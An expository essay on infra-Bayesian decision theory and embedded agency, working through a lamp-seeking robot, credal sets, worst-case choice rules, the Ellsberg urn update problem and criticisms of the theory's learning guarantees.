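# Infra-Bayesian decision theory and the problem of subjective viewpoints for embedded agents

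## Why an agent inside its world struggles to describe it

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can hold beliefs and make decisions in a world it cannot describe completely. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing it in 2020 as a contribution to AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want. In late 2021 they extended it into infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version for agents that regard themselves as part of the physical world. Both theories address problems with the standard mathematical model of a rational agent, in which the agent is outside its world and interacts with it only by sending it actions and receiving observations.

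### A robot with a camera and two motors

A small robot is enough to fix the vocabulary. It stands on a table in a dark room with a lamp somewhere nearby. At each step it runs either its left motor or its right motor (its action), and its camera then delivers a frame, bright or dark (its observation). The agent is whatever chooses the actions; the environment is whatever produces the observations. The record of actions and observations so far is the history, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. "Always run the left motor" is a policy, and so is "keep to the same motor after a bright frame and switch after a dark one". The robot's designer wants it in the light, so a dark frame costs a loss of 1 and a bright frame costs nothing. The robot tries to keep its total loss small. (Many authors count rewards instead, which only flips the sign.)

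Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses. If the lamp is on the left, the left motor produces a bright frame 90% of the time and the right motor 30% of the time. If the lamp is on the right, these figures swap. The robot starts with a prior probability of 0.5 for each hypothesis. It runs the left motor and sees a bright frame. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior probability by the probability of a bright frame under that hypothesis (0.5 × 0.9 for left, 0.5 × 0.3 for right) and rescaling the results to sum to one. The probability that the lamp is on the left rises to 0.75. A dark frame would have lowered it to 0.125.

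An agent's regret is its expected loss minus the expected loss of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Over ten steps, a robot that knew the lamp's position from the start would expect a loss of 1. A robot that stuck to the wrong motor would expect a loss of 7, so its regret would be 6. One that tossed a coin at every step would expect a loss of 4, so its regret would be 3. A robot that learns makes most of its mistakes early, and its regret per step shrinks as the run gets longer. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the results of their own actions, consists of proofs that regret per step shrinks like this.

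### The agent that sits outside

Bayesian reinforcement learning is the robot's procedure with a larger stock of hypotheses. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes the stock as far as it will go: every environment that a computer program could produce. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for rewards. With losses it reads

$$a_k = \arg\min_{a_k} \sum_{o_k L_k} \cdots \min_{a_m} \sum_{o_m L_m} (L_k + \cdots + L_m) \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 L_1 \ldots o_m L_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

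where *a*, *o* and *L* are actions, observations and losses, *q* is a program that plays the part of the environment, *U* is the machine that runs it and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The innermost sum gathers all the programs that would answer a given string of actions with a given string of observations and losses. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, which is a way of writing Occam's razor as a prior. Everything to the left of that sum is planning: AIXI weighs the losses of each possible future, assumes that it will choose well at every later step, and picks its present action accordingly. No computer can carry this out exactly. AIXI is uncomputable, although all the environments it considers are computable.

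*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compares it to someone playing a video game who watches the screen and presses buttons, never suspecting that the game is simulating him. A Cartesian agent is modelled as separate from its environment and linked to it only by actions and observations, whereas an embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about. The robot on the table is embedded because its processor is a physical object like those around it, and somebody can pick it up and rewire it. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy says that an agent comes into existence at some moment and that other things can later destroy or alter it, yet the Cartesian picture treats the boundary between agent and environment as permanently fixed.

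### A world that computes the agent's prediction

An embedded agent's size gives a suggestive but loose argument for why it struggles to describe its world. The agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot store the world in full detail, and a fully detailed model would have to include the agent and the model itself. But a program can contain a copy of its own source code, and a short set of physical laws might describe an enormous universe. Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent smaller than the world could still know the true physics and the initial conditions. It would be unable to work out most of the consequences, however, and the stronger argument concerns those.

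In this version, a computer under the robot's table controls the lamp, and the motors no longer matter. Before each frame, the robot's program calculates *p*, the probability that the frame will be bright. The computer runs a copy of the program on the same history, so it obtains the same *p*. It then keeps the lamp off if *p* is at least one half and turns it on otherwise. The robot therefore assigns a probability of at most one half to each frame that occurs, and at most $2^{-n}$ to the whole sequence after *n* frames.

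Now suppose that the robot's hypotheses include this environment, with a prior probability *w* greater than zero. The computer follows a fixed rule, so under the true hypothesis the frames that actually arrive have probability 1. A Bayesian's probability for a sequence is the average over all its hypotheses, weighted by the prior, so the robot's probability for these frames is at least *w*. But it is also at most $2^{-n}$ for *n* frames. Twenty frames are enough to require *w* to be under one in a million, and since the bound holds for every *n*, *w* must be zero, which contradicts the assumption.

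Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. (Game theorists speak of a prior with a "grain of truth".) The robot cannot satisfy this assumption. A prior that covers more hypotheses would not help, because the argument assumes only that the robot calculates with its prior correctly. The lamp's computer needs only as much computing power as the robot has, plus enough for one more comparison.

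Nobody is likely to build that lamp, but worlds with the same structure are fairly common. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker who must draw the route of an unfinished road while the builders read the map and deliberately build the road differently. They note that rock-paper-scissors has the same structure when each player tries to out-predict the other. Kosoy, in an earlier conversation with Filan, applied the idea to a single person, saying that nobody can tell you what you will do if you might listen and do the opposite. Limited computing power causes problems even without an adversary. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa (the forum names of Appel and Kosoy) argue that an advanced AI is bound to face a non-realizable world, because its environment contains the AI itself and could also contain even more complex agents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement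 Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) adds everyday examples of environments that respond to an agent's dispositions, such as human drivers who learn to anticipate an autonomous car's style.

When realizability fails, a Bayesian agent keeps part of its guarantee. In any world, if *h* is a hypothesis with prior probability π(*h*), the agent's accumulated prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probabilities it gave, exceeds that of *h* by at most log(1/π(*h*)). But this bound is relative to the agent's own hypotheses, and even the best of them may predict poorly. Suppose the robot treats its frames as independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias, while the lamp is on for one step, off for two, on for four, off for eight, and so on. The robot's estimate of the chance of a bright frame will swing forever between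 roughly two thirds and one third, peaking just as each long dark period begins. Demski and Garrabrant list such endless oscillation among the possible failures, along with bad calibration and mistaken causal structure. They also point out that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability. Kosoy told Filan that when one part of the data fits no hypothesis, a Bayesian can also fail to learn the regular part, even if it started with a correct hypothesis about that part.

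One of two repairs that stay close to AIXI is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter proved that, if an adversary picks the actions, this predictor can fail to learn even a very simple environment in which each observation repeats the last action. Whether the agent's own choices would ever produce action sequences that cause this failure is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to sum to one lets it learn any deterministic environment.

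The other repair goes further by using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. If both the robot and the lamp's computer consult one, the robot predicts a one-half chance that the lamp will come on, and this is correct because the lamp comes on at random half the time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction to define agents that predict themselves along with their surroundings and whose hypotheses include worlds containing other agents of the same kind. So realizability and embeddedness can be compatible, but the construction requires unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter, who admire the approach, call its main and serious limitation. It doesn't help a robot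 with a real processor, because the computer under the table can run the robot's actual program.

### Hypotheses written in one agent's observations

The agent would face a second problem even with unlimited computing power. A Cartesian agent's hypothesis must give probabilities for the agent's observations, but the laws of physics only describe fields and particles. To predict the robot's next camera frame from those laws, the hypothesis must also specify which lump of matter is the robot, which of its parts is the camera, and how the state of that part becomes an image. This added part, which specifies where in the physical world the agent's observations and actions are found, is called a bridge rule. Physicists value short theories, but Kosoy described the bridge rule to Filan as something "monstrous", so a hypothesis that includes one is no longer short.

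AIXI and its relatives give shorter hypotheses more weight, and the bridge rule distorts which hypotheses count as short. In Kosoy's example, a towel is thrown over the camera. Suppose two hypotheses share their physics and their bridge rule, but the second adds a clause under which the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes once every pixel is black. This clause is short in the language of frames. If it adds 20 bits (a figure chosen for illustration), the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first. Until a towel lands on the camera, the two assign identical probabilities to every frame, so no amount of experience changes the ratio between their weights. A physicist would have to write the same clause in terms of fields and particles, singling out one camera from everything else in the universe, and the hypothesis would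 then be so long that its weight would be negligible. The Cartesian agent, however, takes seriously the idea that covering its camera might change the laws of nature, along with similar ideas for every other simple pattern of pixels.

A defender of AIXI can answer that this loss is small and happens only once. Before it predicts well, an ideal Bayesian makes mistakes that total only about as many bits as the true hypothesis is long, and a robot that survives one towel has mostly learned about towels. This answer is reasonable for passive prediction but much weaker for an agent that has to act, because some experiments can be tried only once and the time needed to learn can grow far faster than the length of the hypothesis. For example, a lock with a secret code of *n* bits adds only *n* bits to the description of a room, but a robot that can only try codes may need $2^n$ attempts to open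 it.

The Cartesian language cannot express some other questions at all. People favour theories of evolution and cosmology partly because they help explain why observers exist. But a Cartesian agent's hypotheses all begin with its first observation, so earlier events are undefined, as Kosoy noted, and no theory could explain the agent's own existence.

This dependence on viewpoint also makes it hard to compare agents' beliefs and goals. Suppose the robot shares the table with a second agent that has a microphone and a gripper. The robot's hypotheses are rules that turn motor commands into images, and its loss assigns numbers to images. The second agent's hypotheses turn grips into sounds, and its loss assigns numbers to sounds. Neither agent's hypotheses can directly express "the lamp is on", so comparing their beliefs about the lamp, or what they want, requires a translation, which would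 again consist of bridge rules. Identical sensors would not remove the difficulty, because identical images taken from opposite ends of the table correspond to different facts. This is a problem for AI alignment, which aims to build an AI whose values match a person's. Human values may not even be expressible in terms of human inputs and outputs, as Kosoy remarked in the earlier interview with Filan.

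### Choosing when one's own program runs elsewhere

The computer under the table complicates choice as well as prediction. Suppose it now lights the lamp whenever its copy of the robot's program, given the present history, picks the left motor, and that the copy has already run by the time the robot chooses. Causal decision theory treats the choice as an independent intervention and counts only the effects of the action itself. The lamp is already on or off, so the theory gives the robot no reason to prefer either motor. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken, which here is running the left motor, because it indicates that the lamp is on. Functional decision theory has the agent choose as though it were setting the output of its program everywhere the program runs, including on the computer under the table. Updateless decision theory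 has the agent follow the policy that would have seemed best before it made any observations. Kosoy uses the last two names more or less interchangeably, and both theories recommend the left motor here. Demski and Garrabrant note a drawback of the updateless rule: the agent's earlier self must be able to foresee every situation that could arise. This requirement is close to assuming realizability again.

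### Three positions

Kosoy and Appel's original theory keeps the agent at its own viewpoint and makes its beliefs imprecise. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions (a credal set) instead of a single distribution, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set. The agent can then commit to a property such as "every other frame is dark" without holding any opinion about the remaining frames, however complicated they are. Aryal and colleagues defend the same approach and have built a small working agent that uses it.

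In infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel also give up the private viewpoint. They propose that all agents can state their beliefs and values in terms of what programs output and which programs the universe runs. An operation called the bridge transform replaces the bridge rules, and the agent finds its place in the world by looking for where its own source code is running.

Abram Demski has defended the view that beliefs and values are tied to each agent's standpoint, with no shared domain underneath them. He and Garrabrant already leaned toward this view in a remark in their survey. They suggested that everything people value exists only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs, and that this is why people can keep their values when their picture of the underlying physics changes radically.

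## Imprecise beliefs and choice by the worst case

Suppose the robot's camera produces a string of bits, 1 for a bright frame and 0 for a dark one. A fair coin decides every even-numbered bit. The robot doesn't know what decides the odd-numbered bits, which could come from the computer under the table that makes the robot's predictions wrong. Kosoy and Appel's theory lets the robot state what it knows about the even bits without assuming anything about the odd ones.

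### A belief about half of a sequence

The robot's belief is now the set of all probability distributions over bit strings under which each even-numbered bit has a one-half chance of being 1, whatever came before it. In one member of the set, the odd-numbered bits are all 0. In another they follow the binary digits of π, and in another they are whatever the hostile computer produces. Some members are uncomputable. The belief is true if the distribution that governs the bits is in the set, and the robot doesn't have to find that distribution, write it down or calculate with it. So a partial hypothesis can be true even when every complete hypothesis the robot could hold is false.

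A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them, and "closed" means that the set includes its own limit points. The robot's set qualifies because its defining condition is a linear equation (after any history, the probability of continuing with a 1 is half the probability of the history), and averages of solutions to linear equations are also solutions. The expected loss of a credal set *K* is the largest expected loss that any member gives:

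$$E_K[L] = \max_{\theta \in K} \sum_x \theta(x)\, L(x)$$

Closedness ensures that this maximum exists. Convexity doesn't affect decisions, as *A Very Non-Technical Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* explains, because averaging two distributions also averages their expected losses, so the result is never worse than the worse of the two.

Suppose the robot can either guess each bit before it arrives or pass. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess, 0 for a right guess, and 0.6 for passing. On an even bit, guessing has an expected loss of 0.5 under every member of the set, so the robot guesses. On an odd bit, any guess is certain to be wrong under some member, so the robot passes. Its loss per bit is at most 0.55 on average, whatever produces the odd bits. A Bayesian that treats the odd bits as fair coin flips guesses every time and expects a loss of 0.5 per bit, but its average loss is 0.75 if the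 hostile computer produces the odd bits.

Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies, so the robot cannot outwit the computer by tossing a private coin. They exclude this option because a private coin would need random bits that the rest of the world can neither read nor tamper with. Instead, they treat a random number generator as part of the environment. The robot can use one, but it may be uncertain whether the device is biased, insecure or even there.

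When actions affect what happens, the robot needs a credal set for each policy it might follow. A law Λ maps every policy π to the set of distributions over outcomes that the robot considers possible under π. The decision rule picks the policy whose largest expected loss is smallest:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta \in \Lambda(\pi)} E_\theta[L]$$

Diffractor and Vanessa call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution "Murphy". They started with sets of environments but found that these carried redundant information. Suppose a set contains one environment in which the lamp lights only for the left motor and another in which it lights only for the right. If a deterministic robot acts once, either motor may bring light or darkness. Adding a third environment, in which the lamp is always on, doesn't change the possible outcomes for either motor, so the sets with and without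 it represent the same belief. A law removes this redundancy by recording only the possibilities under each policy.

The robot usually considers several laws and gives each a prior weight. It works out the worst case under each law separately, then averages the results by weight. Much of the argument over pessimism depends on this averaging.

### Partial weight

A distribution is either in a credal set or outside it, but Kosoy and Appel also allow intermediate degrees of membership. A contribution is like a probability distribution whose total may be less than one. A supracontribution is a closed, convex, downward-closed set of contributions. "Downward-closed" means that if the set includes a contribution, it also includes all smaller ones. The expected loss is again the maximum over the set. Since losses are never negative, the smaller contributions don't affect this maximum.

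For example, consider the supracontribution generated by a fair coin with weight 1 and an always-heads coin with weight 0.6. If the loss is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the fair coin gives 0.5 and the always-heads coin gives 0.6, so the expected loss is the larger value, 0.6. If the loss is 1 for tails and 0 for heads, the expected loss is 0.5. A distribution's degree of membership is the largest factor that keeps it in the set when multiplied by that factor, which is 0.6 for the always-heads coin.

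Kosoy interprets a credal set as a claim about the world combined with a guarantee. If the true distribution is in the set, the robot's expected loss is at most the calculated figure. If it isn't, there is no guarantee. With a supracontribution, the guarantee weakens gradually. If the true distribution belongs to degree *p*, the expected loss is at most the calculated figure divided by *p*.

### News about an urn

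Updating beliefs on new evidence goes wrong if the agent uses the obvious method, which is to apply Bayes' rule to every member of the credal set. An urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 illustrates the problem. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. The agent can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", and wants the highest guaranteed probability of winning.

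Let *B* be the number of black balls, anywhere from 0 to 60. "Black or yellow" wins with probability 60/90, or 2/3, whatever *B* is. "Red or yellow" wins with probability (90 − *B*)/90, which falls to 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. The agent therefore prefers "black or yellow".

Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it conditions each distribution separately, the probability of black becomes *B*/(30 + *B*), which can be as low as 0, and the probability of red becomes 30/(30 + *B*), which is never below 1/3. The agent therefore prefers "red or yellow" and would pay a small fee to switch. But both bets win on yellow, so the original choice only mattered if the ball was not yellow. An agent that plans to switch in that case has in effect chosen "red or yellow" from the beginning, which guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning.

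The repair has three steps:

1. For each *B*, delete the yellow outcome but do not rescale what remains. Red keeps 30/90 and black keeps *B*/90.
2. Alongside these, store what the agent would have won in the deleted branch. Both bets win on yellow, so this is (60 − *B*)/90.
3. Evaluate each bet by adding the stored value to its value in the remaining branch, and only then take the worst case over *B*.

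"Black or yellow" gets *B*/90 + (60 − *B*)/90, which is 2/3 for every *B*. "Red or yellow" gets 30/90 + (60 − *B*)/90, which is 1/3 at worst. A final rescaling sets a certain win to 1 and a certain loss to 0, but it changes nothing in this example.

| Bet | Guarantee before the news | After conditioning each distribution separately | After carrying the yellow branch forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
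| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The same calculation in losses shows how contributions arise. The loss on yellow is zero under either bet, so the stored value is zero, and the updated belief consists of the original weights without rescaling, 30/90 on red and *B*/90 on black. These total less than one unless *B* is 60. In general, updating a credal set this way produces a belief that no credal set can represent.

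The stored value also depends on what the agent would have done in the other branch. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, restated here as chances of a prize, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it wins if it names the side that came up. In the other, it has a one-half chance of winning after tails whatever it says, but after heads it wins only by saying "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent would have said "tails" after tails, the excluded tails branch was worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" now guarantees a total of 0.25, and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, so "tails" is better. If the agent would have said "heads" after tails, the excluded branch was worth 0 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" now guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees nothing,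 so "heads" is better. Conditioning each environment separately would make the two answers look equally good in both cases.

Kosoy credits the correct rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). For sets of distributions, that paper defines maximum-likelihood rules, under which the agent keeps only the distributions that made the observation most probable and conditions them on it. The two methods agree on the urn. "Not yellow" is most probable when there are 60 black balls, and conditioning on that composition gives 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red. Kosoy reads the rules as equivalent in general. She says that she and Appel mainly added the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, and a new mathematical treatment of the beliefs. She has since doubted whether the project needed an elegant update rule, and thinks good learning algorithms matter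 more.

Under this rule, the agent's preferences after an observation can depend on the prizes for outcomes that the observation has ruled out. If the bets are changed to plain "red" and plain "black", yellow loses both. Before the draw, red then guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning and black guarantees none, so the agent prefers red. The rule preserves this ranking after the news "not yellow", whereas with the original bets the agent preferred black after the same news. A Bayesian's probabilities for red and black would not depend on the prizes attached to a yellow ball that nobody drew. Anyone who wants beliefs to record only evidence will dislike this dependence, but an agent that wants to carry out its own plans needs it.

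Hill (2022) identifies complete ignorance and surprising events as the two situations in which non-Bayesian beliefs are especially difficult to update. If the robot is completely ignorant, its only belief is the set of all distributions over bit strings. Conditioning each one leaves the set of all distributions over the remaining bits, so the robot learns nothing however long it watches. Kosoy and Appel's agent avoids this problem because it starts with many partial hypotheses, and a hypothesis loses influence when every distribution in it made the observed evidence improbable. Surprising events are harder for this agent to handle, especially when they are pleasant.

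### Older rules for imprecise beliefs

Imprecise probability is much older than infra-Bayesianism, and its main theorists disagreed about how an agent with imprecise beliefs should choose. Suppose an agent facing the same urn as before must take one of three tickets. One wins if a black ball is drawn, another wins if a yellow ball is drawn, and the third is a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of winning. The agent has no private coin with which to randomize its choice.

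Isaac Levi, who developed his account from the 1970s, allowed an option only if at least one distribution in the set makes it the best available. Under every distribution, at least one of black and yellow has a chance of at least 1/3, so the lottery ticket is never best and Levi rejects it. He would use the worst case only to choose among the options that remain. Peter Walley, in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, removed an option only if some single rival beats it under every distribution. No ticket here beats another under every distribution, so all three are permissible. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maximin rule in 1989, deriving it from axioms about preferences, including one under which an agent likes to hedge between options it considers equally good. Their agent takes the lottery ticket, because its 30% chance of winning is better than the worst-case chance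 of zero for black or yellow. Kosoy and Appel use the same rule, written in terms of losses.

Walley also interpreted imprecise beliefs in terms of prices. An agent facing the urn would pay nothing for a ticket worth 1 if the ball is black, and would not sell one for less than 2/3. Between these prices it neither buys nor sells. *A Very Non-Technical Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* describes the same behaviour in an agent that can't tell whether a probability is above or below one half and so refuses both sides of an even bet.

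Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung came closer still to Kosoy and Appel's mathematics. They gave each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplying a distribution by its weight gives a contribution. Their decision rule differs from Kosoy and Appel's. For each distribution, Halpern and Leung's agent calculates how much worse an option does than the best option would have done, and multiplies this regret by the distribution's weight. It then chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. The agent updates each weight according to how well the distribution predicted the evidence.

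With equal weights, the black ticket's largest regret against the lottery ticket is 0.3, which occurs when the urn has no black balls. The lottery ticket's largest regret is about 0.37, which occurs when all 60 balls are black. The regret rule therefore picks the black ticket, while the worst-case rule picks the lottery ticket. If the yellow ticket is also available, the black ticket's largest regret rises to 2/3, and the regret rule switches to the lottery ticket.

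Kosoy prefers worst-case loss because of how agents learn. She argues that the closest thing to learning with a regret rule is the adversarial bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks among a few actions while an opponent sets the losses. Results on this problem compare the agent with one that made the best fixed choice throughout. Read as decision theory, they also assume that the opponent doesn't react to the agent's choices. In a world where actions change the agent's state, this kind of learning requires an impractical amount of data. Her argument therefore concerns agents that have to learn, and gives little reason to prefer the worst-case rule for a single draw from an urn.

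### Why plan for the worst?

A rule that considers only the worst case seems to recommend paralysis, such as staying in bed because the ceiling might fall on anyone who gets up. Kosoy replies that her agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, and that it has a prior over many hypotheses, including some that limit the chance of disaster. In her phrase, it assumes the worst only of what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

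A small calculation illustrates this reply. Suppose the robot loses 0.2 if it stays where it is and 1 if it crosses the table and the table collapses. It gives half its prior weight to complete ignorance, under which a loss of 1 is possible whatever it does, and half to a hypothesis that the chance of collapse is at most 1% and nothing else can go wrong. The worst-case expected loss is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 for crossing and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 for staying, so the robot crosses. Complete ignorance adds 0.5 to both options and therefore doesn't affect the choice.

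The result changes if the ignorance is one-sided. If the first hypothesis is replaced by one under which crossing might be fatal but staying put loses only 0.2, crossing still scores 0.505 but staying scores 0.2, so the robot stays. When a mistake does little harm, the robot can test such a hypothesis by crossing occasionally and discard it if nothing happens, but it can't do this when the first mistake is irreversible. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a sceptical essay from 2023, notes that neither classical learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of how to act in such environments. The charge of pessimism still stands on this point, although an unlucky prior can also keep a Bayesian agent from acting.

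The worst-case rule guarantees that if the true distribution belongs to the credal set, the agent's expected loss will not exceed the worst case it calculated. Planning for the best case provides no such limit, and averaging over the set requires a probability for each member, which the agent lacks. However, the guarantee only helps if the set is sensible, and a reader could suspect that an author chose it to justify caution they already favoured. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), from outside the AI safety literature, offers one way to fix the set from data. It uses credal sets to model how data vary between training and actual use, and argues that a learner can infer the credal sets from a finite number of training sets.

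*Performance guarantees* (the 2023 essay) raises a less obvious objection. An agent has learned that touching a hot stove burns its hand. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its hypotheses accounts for so much good luck. Under each hypothesis, Murphy had no reason to allow these events, since withholding them would have done more harm. The worst-case calculation therefore barely constrains what the agent does after such luck, and the agent may touch the stove again.

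Kosoy disputed the story in the comments on the essay but gave a cleaner example of the same weakness. Adapted to the robot, the example assigns a loss of 0 to running the left motor, 0.1 to running the right motor, 0 to a bright frame and 1 to a dark frame. The robot knows nothing about what produces the frames. One policy always runs the left motor. Another runs the right motor after a bright frame and the left motor otherwise. In the worst case every frame is dark, so the two policies behave identically and the rule ranks them equally. But if some frames are bright and the motors have no effect on them, the second policy incurs an extra loss of 0.1 after each bright frame. The rule cannot distinguish between policies whose losses differ only outside the worst case.

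Kosoy's main defence was that touching the stove can be exploration. Early chemists also looked foolish, but their experiments led to fertilizers and medicines. She added that a natural learning algorithm would follow the best policy under some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if a plausible hypothesis favoured doing so. The essay's author replied that an agent burned many times is no longer exploring, and that good weather is an odd reason to lose a guarantee. Kosoy agreed that the existing guarantee does not rule out the behaviour. She proposed a stricter standard based on policies that remain optimal when a little noise disturbs the world, but then found a flaw in it. Two partial hypotheses can both be true, one more detailed than the other, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for both.

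Another possible fix is to add hypotheses that cap the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove, so that ordinary good luck no longer surprises the agent. According to the essay, a cap over any fixed period fails in a world where good and bad stretches keep getting longer. A cap over the agent's whole life fails too, because it would make the hypothesis depend on how long the agent expects to live, which the definition of learning does not permit. The stove objection therefore still exposes a gap in the theory's guarantees, though it doesn't show that a sensible infra-Bayesian agent would burn itself.

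### Why not keep a Bayesian mixture?

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an explanatory post, asked why one shouldn't just combine Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory. The main reason given in reply was realizability, since a better decision rule does not help an agent whose beliefs leave out the true world.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difficulty with a bet. Two yes-or-no questions have independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega picks one question to ask a player, who may answer or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes his answers have no influence on which question he gets. Whatever probabilities he holds, he thinks one of the two answers is at least 50% likely to be right, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and accepts. But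 Omega knows how Bob will answer both questions, and asks him one he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right on both only a quarter of the time, so his average result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of about 48 cents per round.

Ingrid is infra-Bayesian, and her credal set contains every way Omega's choice might depend on the true answers. Whatever pair of answers she gives, Omega asks about her mistakes under some member of the set. Her worst-case payoff from betting is therefore negative, so she declines and loses nothing.

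Bob loses in the example partly because of his assumption about Omega. According to the post, he could drop it, but he would then have to believe in a strange causal structure. He could also learn from his losses, because "I win a quarter of these bets" is a simple hypothesis even if Omega is too complicated for Bob to model. The Bayesian can then ask whether an ordinary mixture of complete hypotheses will pick up simple regularities by itself, even in a world that none of those hypotheses describes.

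A Bayesian mixture can sometimes learn a pattern in part of its data even when none of its hypotheses describes the rest. Solomonoff induction, the predictor used in AIXI, is an example. According to *Performance guarantees*, 2011 results by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane imply that if every even bit is 1, the predictor eventually becomes nearly certain of the even bits, even if no program could produce the odd ones. This is a serious point in favour of the mixture, since "every other bit is fixed" is the standard example used to motivate partial hypotheses. If the even bits are random with a fixed bias, nobody knows whether the predictor always learns the bias. An infra-Bayesian can state either regularity directly as a hypothesis.

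Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, and Kosoy's strongest argument concerns versions limited enough to run on a real computer. People often defend Solomonoff induction by saying that the universe is simple. A limited version would need the universe to be easy to compute as well, and it isn't. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* quotes Kosoy calling a Bayesian's certainty on this point "dogmatic". The infra-Bayesian version needs only some properties of the universe to be simple and easy to compute.

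A commenter on that post questioned whether the obstacle is really that hypotheses are hard to compute. Suppose a learner has to work out which of two functions it is querying. One returns the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can submit a network of *n* points in which every point connects to every other. The first function would return *n* and the second would return 1, so one query is enough to tell them apart. Someone replied that the example works but that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe. That seems right about the universe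 as a whole, but the example shows that an agent can sometimes identify a true hypothesis that it could not simulate.

Partial hypotheses don't protect an agent from every deception either. *Performance guarantees* describes another case, in which an agent chooses between an action that carries a penalty and one that doesn't, and neither affects whether its observations are pleasant or unpleasant. The observations begin to spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of pleasant observations if the agent keeps taking the penalized action until a certain turn. The promised run never comes, and a new message follows with an apology and a bigger promise. With a suitably contrived prior, a Bayesian agent is fooled repeatedly, because the only hypotheses that made the message likely are those in which the promise is kept. An infra-Bayesian agent with a similar prior makes a parallel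 mistake. It reasons that Murphy, if free to choose, would have sent unpleasant observations rather than messages, so a law must be forcing him to send the message and keep the promise. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent both mistakes, but this hasn't been proved for either agent.

Both kinds of agent therefore depend on a good prior, and infra-Bayesianism does not supply one. Kosoy thinks it natural to assume that some prior is both rich enough to be useful and practical to compute with. She points out that a resource-limited version of Solomonoff's prior comes close, failing only because some computations appear to be intrinsically hard, and that deep learning gets broad abilities from simple algorithms. The essay expresses doubt that anyone will prove much about which sets of partial hypotheses are detailed enough to prevent failures like the one with the stove and still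 small enough to fit inside an agent.

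## Decisions when the world contains a predictor of the agent

If the computer under the table consults its copy of the robot's program before lighting the lamp, what the robot sees depends on its policy as well as on which motor it actually runs. An ordinary environment takes only actions as input, so it cannot represent this dependence. Philosophers call such problems Newcomb-like, after a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb that Robert Nozick published in 1969.

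*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes a problem of this kind with two functions. The first, ν, takes the agent's whole policy and the observations so far, and gives probabilities for the next observation. The second assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to each complete outcome. The optimal policy is the one with the lowest expected loss when ν is given that same policy. Someone who knows ν can find the optimal policy by checking every policy. A learning agent needs a hypothesis that depends only on its actions, as in reinforcement learning, but still leads it to the optimal policy.

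### A prediction stored in the state

The post makes the prediction part of the world's hidden state. A state consists of a predicted policy $\hat\pi$ and the observations *o* made so far in the current episode, which is one round of the problem. The agent starts out wholly uncertain about the prediction. Its initial belief allows every $\hat\pi$, so Murphy chooses one. When the agent takes an action *a*, the state changes by this rule:

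$$T(\hat\pi, o;\, a) = \begin{cases} \text{next observation drawn from } \nu(\hat\pi, o) & \text{if } a = \hat\pi(o) \\ 0 & \text{if } a \neq \hat\pi(o) \end{cases}$$

At the end of an episode, Murphy picks a new predicted policy for the next one.

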